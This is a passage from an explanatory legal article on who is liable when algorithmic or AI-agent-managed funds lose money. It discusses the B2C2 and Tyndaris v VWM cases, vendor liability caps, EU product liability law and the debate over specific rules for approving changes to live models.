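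One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what an honest, reasonable trader would think on seeing the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach is attractive because it doesn't reward a firm for having nobody watching. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed trade will stand.

Under the majority's test, the notes of a fund's developer are evidence. If the developer sets an extreme price and writes "this will only fill if the exchange breaks", the fund may have to give back the profit from that trade.

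The test is much harder to apply to a language-model agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and a person had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin. An agent might come up with such a price by itself, minutes before the trade, and neither the person who wrote its prompt nor the vendor's engineers would have known about it. If only their knowledge counts, the other side could almost never prove that anyone had exploited a mistake. The court left this problem for a later case, and courts outside Singapore don't have to follow its judgment.

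### A client sues over a computer's losses

*Tyndaris v VWM* was a dispute between an investment adviser, Tyndaris, and its client. According to a 2019 Bloomberg report, the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan agreed to let a system called K1 manage $2.5 billion for his company, VWM. Only $250 million of that was his own money, and the rest was borrowed. Tyndaris had shown Li simulations with double-digit returns. K1, developed by the Austrian company 42.cx, read news and social media to gauge investors' mood and predict US share prices, then sent orders to a broker.

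K1 started trading in late 2017 and was soon losing money. On one day in February 2018 it lost more than $20 million, which was less than 1 percent of the $2.5 billion but more than 8 percent of Li's own money. VWM ended the arrangement. Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million.

VWM's main complaint was that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. A client can sue on this basis over an AI's losses without having to prove that the AI made a mistake. A court would compare what the salesman said with what the firm knew about its tests, a familiar task in English law. To prove that the trading itself was careless, VWM would have had to show what a competent system would have done with the same news on the same day.

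The parties reportedly settled before trial, so no court ruled on these claims and the case isn't a precedent on who is liable. Lawyers often mention it as a first for AI investing.

### Adviser, developer or vendor?

Li's company made its claim against Tyndaris, not 42.cx. A client usually has a contract only with the adviser, so it claims against the adviser first, even when someone else wrote the software.

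Suppose a vendor updates the language model behind the example fund, the new version misreads a list of prices, and the fund loses $5 million. The fund's claim against the adviser depends on whether the adviser tested the new version against the old one before using it. If it did, it has a good defence, but if it let the update go live without checking it, it probably broke its duty of care. The contract may also matter, because many private funds agree to hold the adviser liable only for gross negligence or worse.

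The adviser can then try to recover the money from the vendor, but standard terms for business software commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the past year. Under such a cap, an adviser who pays $200,000 a year for the model could recover at most that much, or 4 percent of the loss. Investors can also sue the vendor directly, but courts are usually reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses when they had no dealings with the defendant.

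New EU law won't much change who is liable when an AI-managed fund loses money. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not investment losses. In 2025, the European Commission also dropped a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove fault.

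A developer who works for the adviser seldom has to pay for an honest mistake, since employers normally answer for their employees' work. At AXA Rosenberg, the SEC penalised the firm and the chairman who hid the error, but not the two programmers who made it. Developers who deliberately deceive can be charged themselves, as Jian Wu of Two Sigma was.

Regulators likewise hold the firm responsible for what it buys from vendors. The EU regulation explicitly makes a trading firm fully responsible for meeting the rules even when it uses outside software. In the US, the withdrawn outsourcing proposal would have specified the checks advisers must make on vendors. Without it, the general duty of care applies. Legal 500's *SEC Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities For Investment Advisers* (2026) lists reliance on outside providers among the subjects of examinations.

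*Five Considerations*, the Proskauer note, warns that if a vendor trained its model on inside information, the adviser could end up trading on it. US law requires advisers to have policies against that. The law firm suggests examining the vendor's training data or getting a contractual promise that it contains no inside information. Large model companies are unlikely to open their training data to a small fund, so the promise is the realistic option for most advisers, though the liability cap limits how much they can recover if the vendor breaks it.

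The adviser therefore bears most of the risk from the part of the system it controls least. This is fair to investors, who have no way to choose or test the vendor. But a ten-person firm may not have $5 million, in which case investors bear the loss even though the adviser is legally liable. Trustees could ask how much insurance the adviser has and whether it covers errors in a vendor's model.

Private investors who connect their own agent to a broker may have no adviser. According to Proskauer, an SEC official asked in December 2025 whether an AI agent might itself have to register as an adviser, and who is liable when its output is wrong. Registering the agent wouldn't help an investor much unless a company were liable for its errors, because an agent has no money to pay damages.

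### Do agent-run funds need their own rules?

Those who think existing duties are enough point out that the duties describe results and don't depend on technology. An adviser must serve the client's best interest whether it uses a spreadsheet or 44 AI agents. The Proskauer note argues that no separate fiduciary standard applies to AI tools, and quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's warning that lawyers' predictions about new technology are usually wrong. Proskauer advises fund managers, who would have to pay for any new rules, but its argument doesn't depend on that. The SEC's withdrawn proposal supports this view to some extent, because it was broad enough to cover spreadsheets and would have created a lot of work at firms that posed little danger.

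Regulators have also enforced the existing duties, in court and in settlements, against AEGON, AXA Rosenberg, Schwab and Two Sigma without needing a law on algorithms.

The opposing view is that these duties assume somebody made a decision that others can examine later. The CFA Institute post describes a portfolio that slowly builds up too much of one risk even though no single trade breaks a limit. With a traditional manager, investigators could ask who approved the trades and why. When AI agents make thousands of small decisions, nobody may have approved them, and a general duty of care doesn't specify who should have been monitoring the agents. The post recommends that firms approve risk limits as formally as they approve an investment policy statement, and that the people who can change an agent not be the ones who run it. The post is aimed at firms and doesn't call for new laws, but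 the problem it describes is the best argument for them.

The enforcement cases also show a weakness of general duties, which mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. Two Sigma's employees warned about the database in 2019, and the SEC's order came in 2025. If the law had required someone to authorise each substantial change to a live model, as the EU requires of trading firms, the managers would have known in 2019 exactly which control was missing.

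Detailed rules don't reliably prevent failures. Citigroup's London business was subject to the UK's algorithmic trading rules in May 2022, and the FCA found that it had broken them. A firm can also follow a detailed rule without achieving the rule's purpose if, for example, a manager approves 50 model changes a week without reading them.

Both sides accept that the adviser is responsible, but they disagree about whether the law should specify the controls in advance. A short rule could be worthwhile. It could require advisers to name who approves changes to a live model, define which changes need approval based on their effect on the portfolio, and keep a record that the developers can't edit. The rule would cover both a language model's prompt and a parameter in a database, so it wouldn't become outdated when the technology changes. It would cost Two Sigma very little, but a three-person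 adviser might have nobody independent to approve changes, and would then have to hire someone or be exempt.
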